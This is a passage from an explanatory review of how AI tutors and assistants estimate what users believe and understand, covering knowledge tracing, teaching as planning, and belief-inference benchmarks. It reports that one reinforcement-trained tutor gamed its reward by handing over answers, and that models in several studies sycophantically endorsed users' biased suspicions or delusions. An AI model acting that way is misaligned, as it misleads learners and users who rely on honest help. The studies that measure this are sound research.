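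Inverse planning suits a small problem that the designer understands well, such as a form with six fields, where a computer can check every combination. For a problem as large as a whole house, an assistant needs either a shortcut like the particle filter or training beforehand.

All four methods also need some account of what people notice, remember or do, and that account limits what they can infer. Suppose the person in the kitchen was holding a hot pancake and looking for a plate. They walk to the cupboard, pass over the biscuits and keep searching. None of the three explanations in the table mentions plates, but their probabilities still have to add up to 1, so a robot using the table would arrive at 0.91 for the apple and tell the person that it is in the fridge. MindZero proposes its own hypotheses and might include the plate, if the planner or language model used in its training rated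 looking for one as reasonable.

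## Estimating what a learner understands and choosing what to teach next

A person who expects an apple in the cupboard drops that belief on opening it and finding none, but understanding changes more slowly. The evidence for it is also weaker, because a learner can guess a right answer without knowing the skill or make a careless mistake despite knowing it. An assistant that aims for lasting understanding therefore has to combine evidence from many answers. Designers of tutoring programs have studied this problem for decades, and they have far more data than designers of household robots because students answer questions constantly.

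### Bayesian knowledge tracing

In 1995, Corbett and Anderson introduced Bayesian knowledge tracing in a tutor for the programming language Lisp. Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto (2000), in *Modeling Student Knowledge*, explain how the method works and how well it predicted students' test results. The tutor splits programming into small rules and treats each one as a skill that a student either has or hasn't learned. For each skill it keeps a probability of mastery, $L$, which depends on four parameters:

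- **Initial mastery**, $L_0$, is the probability that the student knows the skill before the first exercise.
- **Learning**, $T$, is the probability that a student who doesn't know the skill picks it up during one exercise.
- **Guess**, $G$, is the probability of a right answer from a student who doesn't know the skill.
- **Slip**, $S$, is the probability of a wrong answer from a student who does.

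After each answer, the tutor applies Bayes' rule:

$$P(L \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{L(1-S)}{L(1-S) + (1-L)G}, \qquad P(L \mid \text{wrong}) = \frac{LS}{LS + (1-L)(1-G)}$$

It then allows for the chance that the student learned the skill from the exercise itself:

$$L_{\text{new}} = P(L \mid \text{answer}) + \big(1 - P(L \mid \text{answer})\big)\,T$$

Suppose a Python course has exercises on identifying which environment a program is running in. A student's estimated probability of having mastered this skill is 0.4, and the skill has a slip probability of 0.1, a guess probability of 0.2 and a learning probability of 0.15.

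| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Knows the skill and answers this way** | 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |
| **Doesn't know it and answers this way** | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| **Mastery after Bayes' rule** | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| **Mastery after the learning step** | 0.79 | 0.22 |
| **Chance of getting the next one right** | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Estimated mastery recovers from 0.08 to 0.22 after a wrong answer because the model assumes that students learn as much from an exercise they get wrong as from one they get right.

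The Lisp tutor kept setting problems until every skill in a section reached 0.95. With the numbers above, a skill would reach that level if the student's first two answers were correct, while a student whose first answer was wrong would then need three correct answers.

Developers fit the four parameters to the records of earlier students, and the Lisp tutor then adjusts them to each new student's error rate. If $G$ is greater than $1-S$, the model predicts that students who lack the skill will answer correctly more often than students who have it, so a correct answer lowers the estimate of mastery. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* uses mathematical analysis to identify a range of parameters in which the model behaves as intended.

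In one study, 25 students worked until the tutor judged that they had mastered every skill in five sections. They did 38 required problems and an average of 29 extra ones. On the tests, 56% of them got at least 90% right, compared with 24% of the 21 students who did only the required problems. The extra practice helped, but the study doesn't show that the tutor chose it well, because no group did 29 extra problems picked at random. High schools had less time for practice. At one Pittsburgh school, an average of only 18% of students mastered all the skills in a section before they reached the maximum number of problems and moved on.

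The model doesn't include forgetting, so a skill can't go from learned to unlearned, unlike the memories of the maze user described earlier. It also treats skills as independent, so a student who shows that they understand environments gets no credit for the closely related skill of installing a package in the right one. Nor does it represent specific misconceptions. The programmer who thinks the package is missing would have the same low mastery as someone who had never heard of packages.

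### What newer tracing methods add

Newer methods drop the fixed list of skills and let a neural network learn patterns from large sets of student answers. *Faster, Cheaper, More Accurate* (Bhattacharyya, Mitton and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these methods on 64,000 answers from 1,600 students on an online learning platform. Each method used a student's previous answers to predict whether the next one would be right. The costs cover 40 predictions a year for each of 100,000 students.

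| Method | Predictions right | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| **LLM KT**, a small network that also uses the text of the questions | 72.8% | under $2 |
| **SAKT**, a small network that picks out relevant earlier answers | 72.7% | under $2 |
| **DKT**, a small network that reads answers in order | 71.8% | under $2 |
| **Llama-1B**, a language model trained further on this task | 71.0% | $11,991 |
| **Baseline** that ignores the individual student | 66.5% | |
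| **Gemini-2.5-flash-lite**, with instructions only | 66.5% | $1,230 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B**, with instructions only | 64.6% | $24,741 |
| **GPT-4o-mini**, with instructions only | 58.6% | $2,322 |

Knowing a student's history therefore added about six percentage points at best. The general language models did no better than the baseline, partly because their predictions did not reflect that students usually answer correctly. But these models were small and already old by 2026, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest current models could do.

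The text of the questions added almost nothing here, since LLM KT beat SAKT by only 0.1 points, probably because the small networks had seen the same questions in training and could learn how hard each was from its number alone. Text should help more when a question is new. Norris, Gal and Bulathwela (2025), in *Next Token Knowledge Tracing*, trained language models to read a student's history and the next question as one piece of text. They report significantly better predictions than the best neural methods, and a much larger advantage on new questions and new students.

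Language models can predict what a student will write as well as whether it will be right. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) tests this separately. The difference matters for teaching, as in Bhattacharyya and colleagues' example of a student who knows that six pencils cost £1.50 and says that three cost "0.75p". A system that records only right and wrong would lower its estimate of the student's arithmetic, but the answer shows that the student halved the price correctly and then confused pounds with pence.

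The methods that bring these gains are harder to interpret. With Bayesian knowledge tracing, a teacher can look up a student's mastery of a skill and check how each answer changed it. A neural network stores its estimate as a long list of numbers with no agreed meaning, and critics of DKT found that it can make inconsistent predictions for similar states of knowledge. A language model can explain its prediction in words, but *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling* (2025) warns that such explanations may be made up. If an assistant knows only that a student has a 35% chance of answering correctly, it can tell that the student needs help but not what to explain.

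### Teaching as planning

A tutor that has a student practice each skill until the estimated probability of knowing it reaches 0.95 decides when to stop, but it doesn't compare different ways of teaching. In *Faster teaching by POMDP planning*, Rafferty, Brunskill and colleagues (2011) modeled the choice of how to teach as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), with the student's knowledge as the hidden state. Knowledge tracing's guess and slip probabilities correspond to the POMDP's observation probabilities, and its learning probabilities correspond to the transition probabilities.

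In their main task, a student has to work out which of the numbers 0 to 5 each of six letters represents. There are 720 possibilities. The teacher can choose among three kinds of action:

- An example, such as "B + F = 5", gives the student information and takes 7.0 seconds.
- A quiz, such as "A + C = ?", tells the teacher something about the student and takes 6.6 seconds.
- A question with feedback does both and takes 12.0 seconds.

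To predict the effect of an action, the teacher needs a model of how the student learns. Rafferty and colleagues tried three models. A memoryless learner holds one guess about all six letters until an example contradicts it, then switches to any guess that fits that example. A learner with memory also makes the new guess fit recent examples. A continuous learner assigns a probability to every possibility and rules out those an example contradicts. All three sometimes ignore an example or answer at random.

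The planner looks a few actions ahead and chooses the one with the lowest expected cost:

$$Q_d(b, a) = C(a) + \gamma \sum_z P(z \mid b, a)\, \min_{a'} Q_{d-1}(b_z, a')$$

Here $b$ is the teacher's belief about the student, $C(a)$ is the time an action takes, $z$ is a possible answer, and $b_z$ is the teacher's belief after that answer. The planner looks $d$ actions ahead, with $d = 2$ in this task. At the end of this lookahead, it adds a penalty proportional to the probability that the student still doesn't know the letters.

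Rafferty and colleagues later added another task and more detail, and Brückner and Nioche (2020), in *[Re] Faster Teaching via POMDP Planning*, tried to reproduce the simulations. Brückner and Nioche ran each teacher 50 times with each kind of simulated student, stopping a run after 120 teaching actions if the student had not learned the letters. The table gives the median number of seconds spent teaching the letters, with failure rates in brackets where some students did not learn them within that limit.

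| Teacher | Memoryless student | Student with memory | Continuous student |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Random actions** | 937 (50%) | 111 | 69 |
| **Most informative example** | 462 (32%) | 42 | 42 |
| **Planner assuming no memory** | 313 (22%) | 63 | 42 |
| **Planner assuming memory** | 466 (18%) | 42 | 42 |
| **Planner assuming a continuous learner** | 795 (96%) | 42 (26%) | 42 |

Planning did much better than acting at random, but only about as well as a simpler method that always showed the example that would rule out the most possibilities and never asked a question. In the other task, where students had to discover a rule such as "multiples of 7" from examples, the original study found a clear advantage for planning, but Brückner and Nioche did not. In one case, the simple method took 12 seconds in their simulations and about 230 in the original study.

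The last row shows how an overly optimistic learner model can end teaching too early. The model assumes that the student rules out everything an example contradicts and doesn't go back to it, so after several examples the planner treats the letters as learned. After 12 actions it chose only quizzes, the action with the smallest penalty. Students who were still wrong got no more examples and usually never corrected their mistakes.

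Real students are probably not memoryless. Brückner and Nioche infer from the original paper that most human learners in that study learned the concepts, while simulated memoryless students often failed. They did not themselves run experiments with people.

### When a quiz is worth its time

A quiz without feedback teaches the student nothing in this model, so it can only pay for itself by improving what the teacher does next. Take the student with a mastery of 0.4 again. The course can give a ten-minute lesson on environments, which always works, or skip it. If it skips the lesson and the student doesn't know the material, the student loses 20 minutes later on. A one-minute quiz has the same guess and slip probabilities as before. The expected costs in minutes are

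$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{give the lesson:}\quad & 10 \\
\text{skip it:}\quad & 0.6 \times 20 = 12 \\
\text{quiz first:}\quad & 1 + 0.48 \times 5 + 0.52 \times 10 = 8.6
\end{aligned}
$$

The student has a 0.48 probability of answering correctly, and a correct answer raises the estimated probability of mastery to 0.75. Skipping the lesson then wastes only 0.25 × 20 = 5 minutes on average, so the course skips it. After a wrong answer, the course gives the lesson. The quiz saves an average of 1.4 minutes compared with the best choice without it.

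If the mastery estimate started at 0.05, a correct answer would raise it only to 0.19, and the student would still need the lesson. If it started at 0.95, a wrong answer would lower it only to 0.70, and the student should still skip the lesson. The quiz would waste a minute in both cases because no answer could change the decision.

This helps explain why quizzes had so little effect in the simulations. A student who learns quickly from examples needs more of them at first, regardless of how they answer a quiz, and the planners with a simpler model of the learner gave a quiz only after eight or nine examples.

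### Training a tutor to hold back the answer

In an open-ended conversation, a tutor can say anything, including the answer, and must choose how much to tell the student. Researchers call this choice the assistance dilemma, because too little help leaves the student stuck and too much leaves nothing to work out. Language models tend to tell too much because developers train them to answer questions.

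One remedy is to train a tutor by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025), in *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, had a tutor model hold whole conversations about math problems with another language model, which played the student. The reward was

$$r = r_{\text{sol}} + (r_{\text{ped}} - 1)\,\lambda$$

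Here $r_{\text{sol}}$ is how often the student solves the problem after the conversation. $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 1 if other language models judge that the tutor was helpful and didn't give the answer away, and 0 otherwise. $\lambda$ is the penalty applied when $r_{\text{ped}}$ is 0.

With no penalty, the tutor raised the student's success rate by 36.2 percentage points but gave away the answer in 89.5% of conversations, sometimes by asking a question as trivial as "2+3=?". With $\lambda = 0.75$, the gain was 25.3 points and the tutor gave away the answer 10.6% of the time. With $\lambda = 1.5$, the figures were 21.2 points and 5.4%. This trade-off arose because the student took the test on the same problem and could still read the tutor's messages, so copying the answer would count as learning.

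*Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues* (2025) describes a tutor trained for a shorter-term goal, which is to get a correct next reply from a simulated student while following good teaching practice. The tutor significantly raised the chance of a correct reply, but a tutor can also raise that chance by making the next question easier.

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed the test. After the conversation, their simulated student attempts a new problem with the same structure but different numbers or a different story. It can see its own messages but not the tutor's. If it solves such problems at a rate of $p_{\text{pre}}$ before the conversation and $p_{\text{post}}$ after it, a positive gain counts as

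$$\Delta = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}}$$

so going from 0.4 to 0.55 gives 0.25, a quarter of the possible improvement. The tutor earns this reward, with a reduction for long-winded replies and reasoning, only if everything it told the student was correct and it didn't hand over the solution. Otherwise it gets a penalty.

Macina and colleagues expected the new test to remove the benefit of telling students the solution. It largely did, but a small tutor trained without the two conditions on correctness and telling still gave away the solution in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% under the full method. The student's gain hardly differed (0.23 and 0.25). Tutors that gave away most answers still produced gains of 0.13 to 0.14 in the same test, so much of the improvement came from the student's own attempts.

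The largest tutor, with 27 billion parameters, raised the gain from 0.22 to 0.29. It gave away the solution in 9% of conversations, at least as often as before training. On conversations from another dataset, a scoring model rated its replies above those of human teachers 89% of the time, up from 82%. After training, the tutor asked students to justify a step in 21.8% of its moves, up from 9.0%, although the reward did not include this. It also stopped assigning independent work. Good teachers gradually withdraw help so that students can later manage alone, but a reward that covers only one problem gives no credit for this.

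None of these three projects tested its tutor on real students. The simulated student in the last one is a language model that stays fixed throughout, so it can't remember a lesson. It does better on the new problem because it can reread what it wrote. A person might forget their notes by the next day, or might understand the method without writing anything down.

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) describes a tutor, already in use, in which a separate program rather than the language model decides how much help each reply may give. The program reads the record of what the student knows and sets the limit on an eight-level scale. Another program removes solution code, and a second language model checks risky replies. After full solutions were blocked, the tutor still gave too much away by naming the exact bug. When Pisan fixed that, the tutor began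 to recite too many general facts. The design draws on a randomized study in which an unrestricted chatbot improved students' practice scores but lowered their later test scores, while a version that guided them did not lower later test scores.

### Does predicting the next answer show understanding?

A system can predict answers well without capturing what a student understands. Corbett and colleagues found evidence of this when they investigated why their model overestimated test scores by about 8%. Low motivation didn't explain the error, since students who fell short of the prediction spent longer on the test. Forgetting didn't explain it either, because the error was no larger for material students had learned earlier.

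They concluded that some students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor. For example, the tutor displayed a checkmark beside each skill rated as mastered, so a student could pick a command by looking for one without a checkmark. The model's estimates correctly reflected that these students were solving the tutor's problems. The less a student knew about the underlying facts of the language, the more the model overestimated that student's test score (a correlation of −0.63).

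In a follow-up, one group used the standard tutor and another got extra feedback about those facts. Both groups met the tutor's criterion for mastery after almost the same number of problems (39.8 and 38.7). On the test, the standard group averaged 86% and the extra-feedback group averaged 96%. Half of the standard group and nine-tenths of the extra-feedback group scored at least 90%. The tutor's estimates did not reflect this clear difference in understanding.

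The accuracy figures for newer methods raise a similar doubt. A method that ignores the student is already right two-thirds of the time, and a network can improve on that by learning which questions are hard and which students usually do well, without modeling why a student gets a question wrong. Predicting the exact wrong answer is a harder test, since a system that predicts "0.75p" has at least linked the student to a particular kind of mistake. Predicting which explanation would correct that mistake would be even more convincing.

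How much this matters depends on what the programmer needs to be able to do. If they only need to run one program, it's enough to predict whether they will pick the right environment. If they need to work without help next month, the assistant has to ask a question unlike the ones they practiced on. A programmer who has learned to switch environments after every "module not found" error will appear to understand these errors until one occurs because a package really is missing.

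## Inferring beliefs from conversation

A tutor can collect dozens of answers about one skill, but a chatbot may get only one sentence from a user. Language models can often guess the belief behind such a sentence because they have learned from huge amounts of text what people in particular situations tend to think and say. Unlike inverse planning, this doesn't require a list of possible beliefs in advance. But the guess may be wrong, and even when it is right, the model may not use it in its answer.

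The simplest method is to prompt the model to describe the user's beliefs before it replies. Developers can also use a program to record what each person has seen, train a model to describe the user's beliefs, or estimate those beliefs from the model's internal activations.

### A ledger of who saw what

A model that reads a whole story knows things that the characters don't, and it often answers from its own knowledge instead of theirs. Qian, Liu and Ji (2026), in *UserHarness*, call this "perspective leakage". Their method, which appeared in May 2026, needs no training. The model helps turn the story into a list of events, and a program around the model (the harness) goes through them in order:

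1. It works out what each person $u$ could observe of the true situation $E_t$, written $O_t^u = \Omega(E_t, u)$.
2. It updates that person's beliefs from the observation alone: $B_t^u = \Gamma(B_{t-1}^u, O_t^u)$.
3. It works out what the person would do, given their goal and those beliefs: $A_t^u = \pi(G^u, B_t^u)$.
4. It updates the true situation to reflect what happened.

To answer a question, the harness rejects any option that would require a person to know something they hadn't observed.

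The ledger can also cover what one person believes about another's beliefs. Suppose Ana and Ben share a Python project.

| Event | Program runs in | Ana believes | Ben thinks Ana believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana and Ben set the program to run in environment A** | A | A | A |
| **Ben switches it to environment B while Ana is away** | B | A | A |
| **Ben sends Ana a message about the switch, and she doesn't open it** | B | A | B |

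If Ana asks why her package has vanished, the assistant can tell that she is thinking of environment A and that Ben sees no need to explain. But UserHarness updates the beliefs it attributes to people who can access a message, so an assistant that doesn't know Ana left the message unopened will wrongly assume she knows about the switch.

Qian and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions about what people in short scenarios believe, want or will do. The table gives average accuracy for two models. The middle column shows their accuracy when instructed to keep a similar ledger in their own words.

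| Model | Asked directly | Told to keep a ledger | UserHarness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | 45.9% | 49.8% | 95.0% |
| **GPT-5.4** | 72.6% | 77.7% | 95.6% |

Instructions alone helped only a little and made some small models worse. Qwen3-8B, for example, fell from 51.9% to 37.8%. The best single-model result, 95.9% with Claude Opus, was 13.5 points above AutoToM, one of MindZero's baselines.

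These scenarios are easier than real conversations because the text describes the relevant events, whereas a chatbot seldom knows what is on the user's screen or which messages the user has read. The researchers also adapted the harness to each benchmark. *Social World Models* (2025) proposes a similar record of events and perspectives for free-form narratives, which often omit such details.

### Inferring a belief and acting on it

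The people in those scenarios don't ask the model for help. In BASIS, the benchmark that supplied the package example, they do. Ruan and colleagues give a model what the user saw ($o$), what the user requested ($g$) and the first $k$ turns of a history $\tau$, where $k$ is 0, 5 or 10:

$$x = (o, g, \tau_{\le k})$$

The model is not given the user's belief $b$, the true state $s^*$ or the user's profile, which covers background, expertise and preferences. In principle, it should apply Bayes' rule, where the observation and request set the prior for each belief and the history supplies the evidence. Bayes' rule only describes the task, since the model writes its answer without doing this calculation.

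The benchmark has 390 cases, of which 120 concern personal preferences, 100 education, 100 software and 70 culture. In every case, the user has a false belief that matters. In one, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. The model InternLM suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it blend, while GPT-5 corrected the assumption and suggested a better way to prepare the paste.

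Ruan and colleagues prompted the model in two ways. In the separate condition, it got three unconnected requests, for the user's belief, the profile and a solution. In the inference-guided condition, it got a single prompt to infer the belief and profile and use them in its solution. Another model scored the answers against checklists. The table gives solution scores out of 100, averaged over the four domains.

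| Model | Separate, no history | Inference-guided, no history | Inference-guided, 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| **Claude-Sonnet-5** | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| **Gemini-3.8-Flash** | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| **Qwen3.8-27B** | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| **Qwen3.5-9B** | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| **DeepSeek-R1-32B** | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol gained 13 points when instructed to infer the belief and use it. It could already infer many of these beliefs in the separate condition, where it scored 57.3 for beliefs on the software cases but only 24.0 for solutions. Scores from different checklists aren't strictly comparable, but this gap and the 13-point gain both suggest that inferring a belief when asked and using it unasked are separate abilities, and that current models are much worse at the second.

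Extra reasoning in general doesn't explain the gain. When told to think step by step, with no mention of beliefs, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 26.0. Giving models the user's correct belief and profile generally improved their solutions. Every model's average score fell when it was given a different user's belief and profile instead.

The 13 points may still overstate the benefit. The researchers had a language model write the checklists and told it to require that answers explicitly refute the user's misconception. An answer that fixed the problem without mentioning the mistake would lose points, and a prompt about beliefs makes a model more likely to mention it. The judge, Qwen3.8-27B, was also one of the six models tested. Human experts agreed with its scores 83% to 87% of the time on a sample of 300, so it seems to have applied the checklists properly, but that agreement doesn't show that the checklists'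 criteria are the right ones.

Conversation history helped more than the instruction did, and most of the gain came in the first few turns. But these histories were probably more revealing than real ones, because a language model wrote each one to fit a known belief and the quality check favored those that pointed only to that belief.

Every user in BASIS is wrong about something, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model would "correct" a user who was right.

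### Real coding chats

In practice, users are often right. Ruan and colleagues had people with software expertise read 100 real conversations between programmers and coding agents. In 53 of them, the programmer's instruction was complete and correct. In the other 47, it left out something necessary (24), contained a mistake (14) or did both (9). The readers traced 25 of these problems to the programmer's limited view of the project, and 17 to the programmer's preferences, experience or expertise.

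Following the instruction literally would not have fully solved the problem in any of the 47 conversations, but the agents still followed it literally in 22. In 16, they asked a question but kept to the programmer's mistaken view of the problem. They noticed that the instruction was not enough and adapted in only 9 (19.1%).

The 47% is probably too high for coding requests in general, because the sample included only conversations with more than eight turns, and conversations that go smoothly tend to end sooner. The 19.1% comes from so few cases that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 33%.

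### Training and reading activations

An instruction to think about the user's beliefs works only if someone includes it. To make the habit permanent, Ruan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 6,522 synthetic cases with histories. The model had to write down the user's belief and profile before its solution, and it earned

$$r = 0.1\,r_{\text{format}} + 0.25\,r_b + 0.25\,r_p + 0.4\,r_{\text{sol}}$$

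where the terms reward the required layout, the belief, the profile and the solution. MindZero learned without anyone telling it what people were thinking, but this method needs the correct belief for every training case.

Training raised the model's average solution score from 31.6 to 41.1 with ten turns of history, but by only 4 points with no history, so it helped most when there was evidence to interpret. In one case, a developer blamed a failed database connection on incorrect certificate paths. The untrained model tidied up the paths, while the trained one found that the program wasn't passing on its security settings. With ten turns, scores also rose by 9 points on the culture cases, even though the training data included none. This suggests the model learned more than facts about the training topics, but part of what it learned may just be the habit of naming a misconception.

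A model may also hold information about the user that it never writes down. As it reads a conversation, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can collect the activations $h$ from conversations in which they know what the user believed, and fit a simple classifier, or probe, to them:

$$P(\text{user thinks the package is missing} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + c)}}$$

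The weights $w$ and the constant $c$ come from the labeled conversations. The probe then gives an estimate for a new conversation without anyone questioning the model. The same method can estimate attributes such as the user's age or expertise.

An accurate probe doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects. The probe may also be responding to a word that often accompanies the belief. Researchers can test for use by changing the activations and checking whether the answers change. In *CoSToM*, Deng (2026) starts from a similar gap between what models know internally and what they do. Deng traced which layers of a model encode basic features of theory of mind and adjusted the activations there, which improved the model's social reasoning and dialogue. The work concerns theory of mind in general, though, so it doesn't show that a probe can reliably detect one user's mistake.

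### Do better theory-of-mind scores help people?

Researchers usually test theory of mind in language models with multiple-choice questions about stories. In *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked whether methods that raise those scores also improve conversations. They applied four methods to Llama-3.1-8B but could run only three of them on GPT-4o. Two methods prompted the model, one to take the person's perspective and one to think ahead and reflect. The other two trained the model further, one on example answers and one by reinforcement learning.

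None of the methods improved overall results by a statistically significant amount on tasks with a measurable goal, such as math, coding and document editing. On one set of questions with simulated users, GPT-4o was right 83.2% of the time and its best variant 83.4%. All four Llama variants did worse overall than the original Llama.

The prompts did help in simulated counseling, where GPT-4o's average rating rose from 7.37 to 7.58. Training slightly improved Llama's listening but lowered its ethics ratings by up to 0.40.

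Gong and colleagues then had 100 people discuss a personal problem, such as a job crisis, over three rounds. In each round, participants ranked anonymous replies from the variants of one model. GPT-4o with the perspective prompt had an average rank of 2.43, compared with 2.53 for the original. Random ranking would give 2.5. The differences were not significant for either model ($p = 0.52$ and $0.94$).

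This result is compatible with BASIS because the two studies covered different situations. Every user in BASIS has a false belief that gets in their way, so finding it helps the model, whereas someone who asks a math question may just need the answer. The conversation study also used two models that were old by 2026 and methods taken from work on stories. Its result is good evidence that scores on story tests are a poor guide to usefulness, but it only weakly suggests that modeling the user doesn't help.

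Neither study compared a model's estimate with a belief that a real user had reported. *The Hidden Puppet Master* made this comparison for changes in belief, measuring how people's beliefs shifted in 1,035 conversations with language models. Leading models' predictions correlated with the measured shifts at only 0.3 to 0.5 and were systematically too small. An assistant with this weakness would underestimate how much its own messages were changing the user's mind.

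### Keeping track of several people

An assistant in a team channel has to know who has heard what. FANToM, a test from 2023, uses small talk in which people leave, miss something and come back. Under its strictest scoring, a model gets credit for a conversation only if it correctly answers every question about what the participants believe and know. The best model in 2023 scored 12.3%. In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the test, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, compared with 87.5% for people in the original study.

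Models did better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew something. People did about equally well on both, as expected if they were using a single picture of the conversation. Some official answers are debatable. In one conversation, Collin calls Nina "Elena" when he greets her, and Elena had heard his story earlier. The official answer is that Collin thinks Nina doesn't know the story, but he may well think she does.

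*LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind*, by Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, tested three language models on recorded conversations between pairs doing a search task. One person explored a site while the other gave directions from an incomplete map. The models read six transcripts, totalling 1,142 utterances, and after each utterance recorded what both partners believed and intended. Two people who also had video of the search made the answer key, and another language model compared the three models' records with it.

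The records of one model, o3-mini, differed from the key about once per utterance. In just over half of these cases, the model had added a plausible but unsupported belief or goal, one that the key neither confirmed nor contradicted. The models also had trouble with spatial reasoning and with the hesitations and broken sentences of natural speech.

Such errors may not show in a transcript. *Mind or Message?* (2026) describes negotiations between AI agents in which questions about the hidden states have exact answers, and finds that agents can sound fluent while failing to infer those states. A prompt can also help. When Ruan and colleagues told AI agents to consider what the other agents knew and thought, the agents' scores on one collaborative test rose from 67.4 to 75.3 with one model and from 71.5 to 79.2 with another.

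### Hearing only one side

When a user describes a quarrel with someone else, the assistant has to infer the user's beliefs without simply adopting them. *Verifiable Social Reasoning for LLM Assistants* (Google Research, November 2026) tests this with a simulation in which a character with a hidden motive interacts with several others, including one who represents the user. The simulated user then tells the assistant what happened, and the assistant has to infer the motive. The researchers choose the motive, so they know the right answer, and they can also make the simulated user more confident or more insecure.

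*AI越聊越懂你，还是越聊越迎合你？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that researchers tested 12 models and released more than 20,000 samples. The models were clearly more accurate when they were given the events directly than when they had only the user's account, and they were least accurate when that account was biased. For example, a worker may complain that a colleague is targeting them when the colleague meant to help. In some cases, the models endorsed such suspicions even though the facts didn't support them.

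Longer conversations didn't reliably fix this, because the models tended to stay consistent with what they had already said. More history helped in BASIS, where the extra turns showed what the user had done and seen. More of the same one-sided account adds little, and an assistant that has already agreed with the user may treat its own agreement as further evidence.

Luthra (2026), in *Models Can Critique Delusions in Isolation but Revert to Affirming Them*, found a similar pattern with simulated users. Models criticized delusional claims in isolation but affirmed the same claims in conversation. A model told to be honest pushed back at first, but affirmed the claims again within a few turns. Most of these experiments used one model and small samples, so the explanation is still uncertain.

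Assistants may also agree too readily because they misjudge what the user wants. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026) suggest that models underestimate how often people want information rather than reassurance. Their method has a model state its assumptions about the user so that someone can check them.

### Stereotypes and clarifying questions

An assistant may decide that a user is a beginner and infer from this that the user thinks the package is missing. The inference may be right, but it isn't based on anything the user said about the package. *System prompts vs partner adaptation in LLMs* cites earlier research in which language models stereotyped users based on implicit cues.

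In Bayes' rule, facts about beginners in general belong in the prior, and what this user says and does belongs in the likelihood. Suppose 80% of beginners with this error think the package is missing. The user then writes, "It shows up in my package list." Someone who thinks the package is missing might write this with probability 0.05, and someone who suspects the environment with probability 0.5. The probability that the user thinks it is missing falls to

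$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.05}{0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.29.$$

An assistant that explains how to install packages to a user who has already shown they know how is relying on a stereotype. Designers can test for this by changing only a cue about the user's group, such as a name or dialect. If the conversation already contains direct evidence of what the user believes, the assistant's estimate of those beliefs should barely change, but it should change a lot when designers alter the evidence instead.

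An assistant can often correct a mistake without knowing much about the person who made it. In BASIS, GPT-5.6-Sol with ten turns of history averaged 68.4 for solutions but only 41.8 for user profiles.

Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 0.6 to the programmer thinking the package is missing and 0.4 to the programmer suspecting the environment. When the evidence leaves this much doubt, the assistant can ask. But the answer is informative only if people with different beliefs would be likely to answer differently.

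| Question and answer | Probability if they think it is missing | Probability if they suspect the environment | New probability that they think it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"Which version should I reinstall?" "The latest."** | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.60 |
| **"Where have you looked for it?" "Nowhere, the error says it's missing."** | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| **"Where have you looked for it?" "It works in my other project."** | 0.05 | 0.7 | 0.10 |

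Asking about the version takes for granted that the package needs reinstalling, so the assistant can't learn from the answer whether the programmer has the wrong idea. The agents did something similar in 16 of the 47 coding chats with a flawed instruction. Asking where the programmer has looked also lets them mention something the assistant hadn't considered, such as a colleague who changed the project's settings that morning.

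## Choosing what to show, say or ask

Asking where the programmer has looked is only one possible intervention. The general rule for choosing is to predict the user's state after each intervention, then pick the one that lands nearest the target at an acceptable cost:

$$m^* = \arg\min_m \Big[ D\big(c^*, \hat c(m)\big) + \lambda\, C(m) \Big]$$

Here $c^*$ is the target state, $\hat c(m)$ is the state that the user model predicts after intervention $m$, and $D$ is the distance between them. $C(m)$ measures the time and attention that the intervention takes, and $\lambda$ sets how much $C(m)$ counts. Silence takes no time or attention, so any other choice has to bring the user enough closer to the target to justify the interruption. Zhu and colleagues' penalties for reminders and suggested moves are examples of $C(m)$.

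Questions don't quite fit this formula because they mainly change the assistant's estimate rather than the user's beliefs. As with a tutor's quiz, a question is worth asking when the answer could change what the assistant does next.

### Measuring the distance between two beliefs

When the target is a belief, one way to measure distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the assistant gives probability $b(s)$ to each possible state of the world and the user gives it $b_H(s)$, then

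$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(b \,\|\, b_H) = \sum_s b(s) \ln \frac{b(s)}{b_H(s)}.$$

The result is zero when the two agree and grows as they diverge. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Suppose a pilot is landing a spacecraft, and the assistant gives 0.9 to "tilted" and 0.1 to "level". One display would bring the pilot's probability of "tilted" to 0.6, and another would bring it to 0.85:

$$
\begin{aligned}
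\text{pilot at 0.6:}\quad & 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.6} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.4} = 0.226 \text{ nats} \\
\text{pilot at 0.85:}\quad & 0.9 \ln\tfrac{0.9}{0.85} + 0.1 \ln\tfrac{0.1}{0.15} = 0.011 \text{ nats}
\end{aligned}
$$

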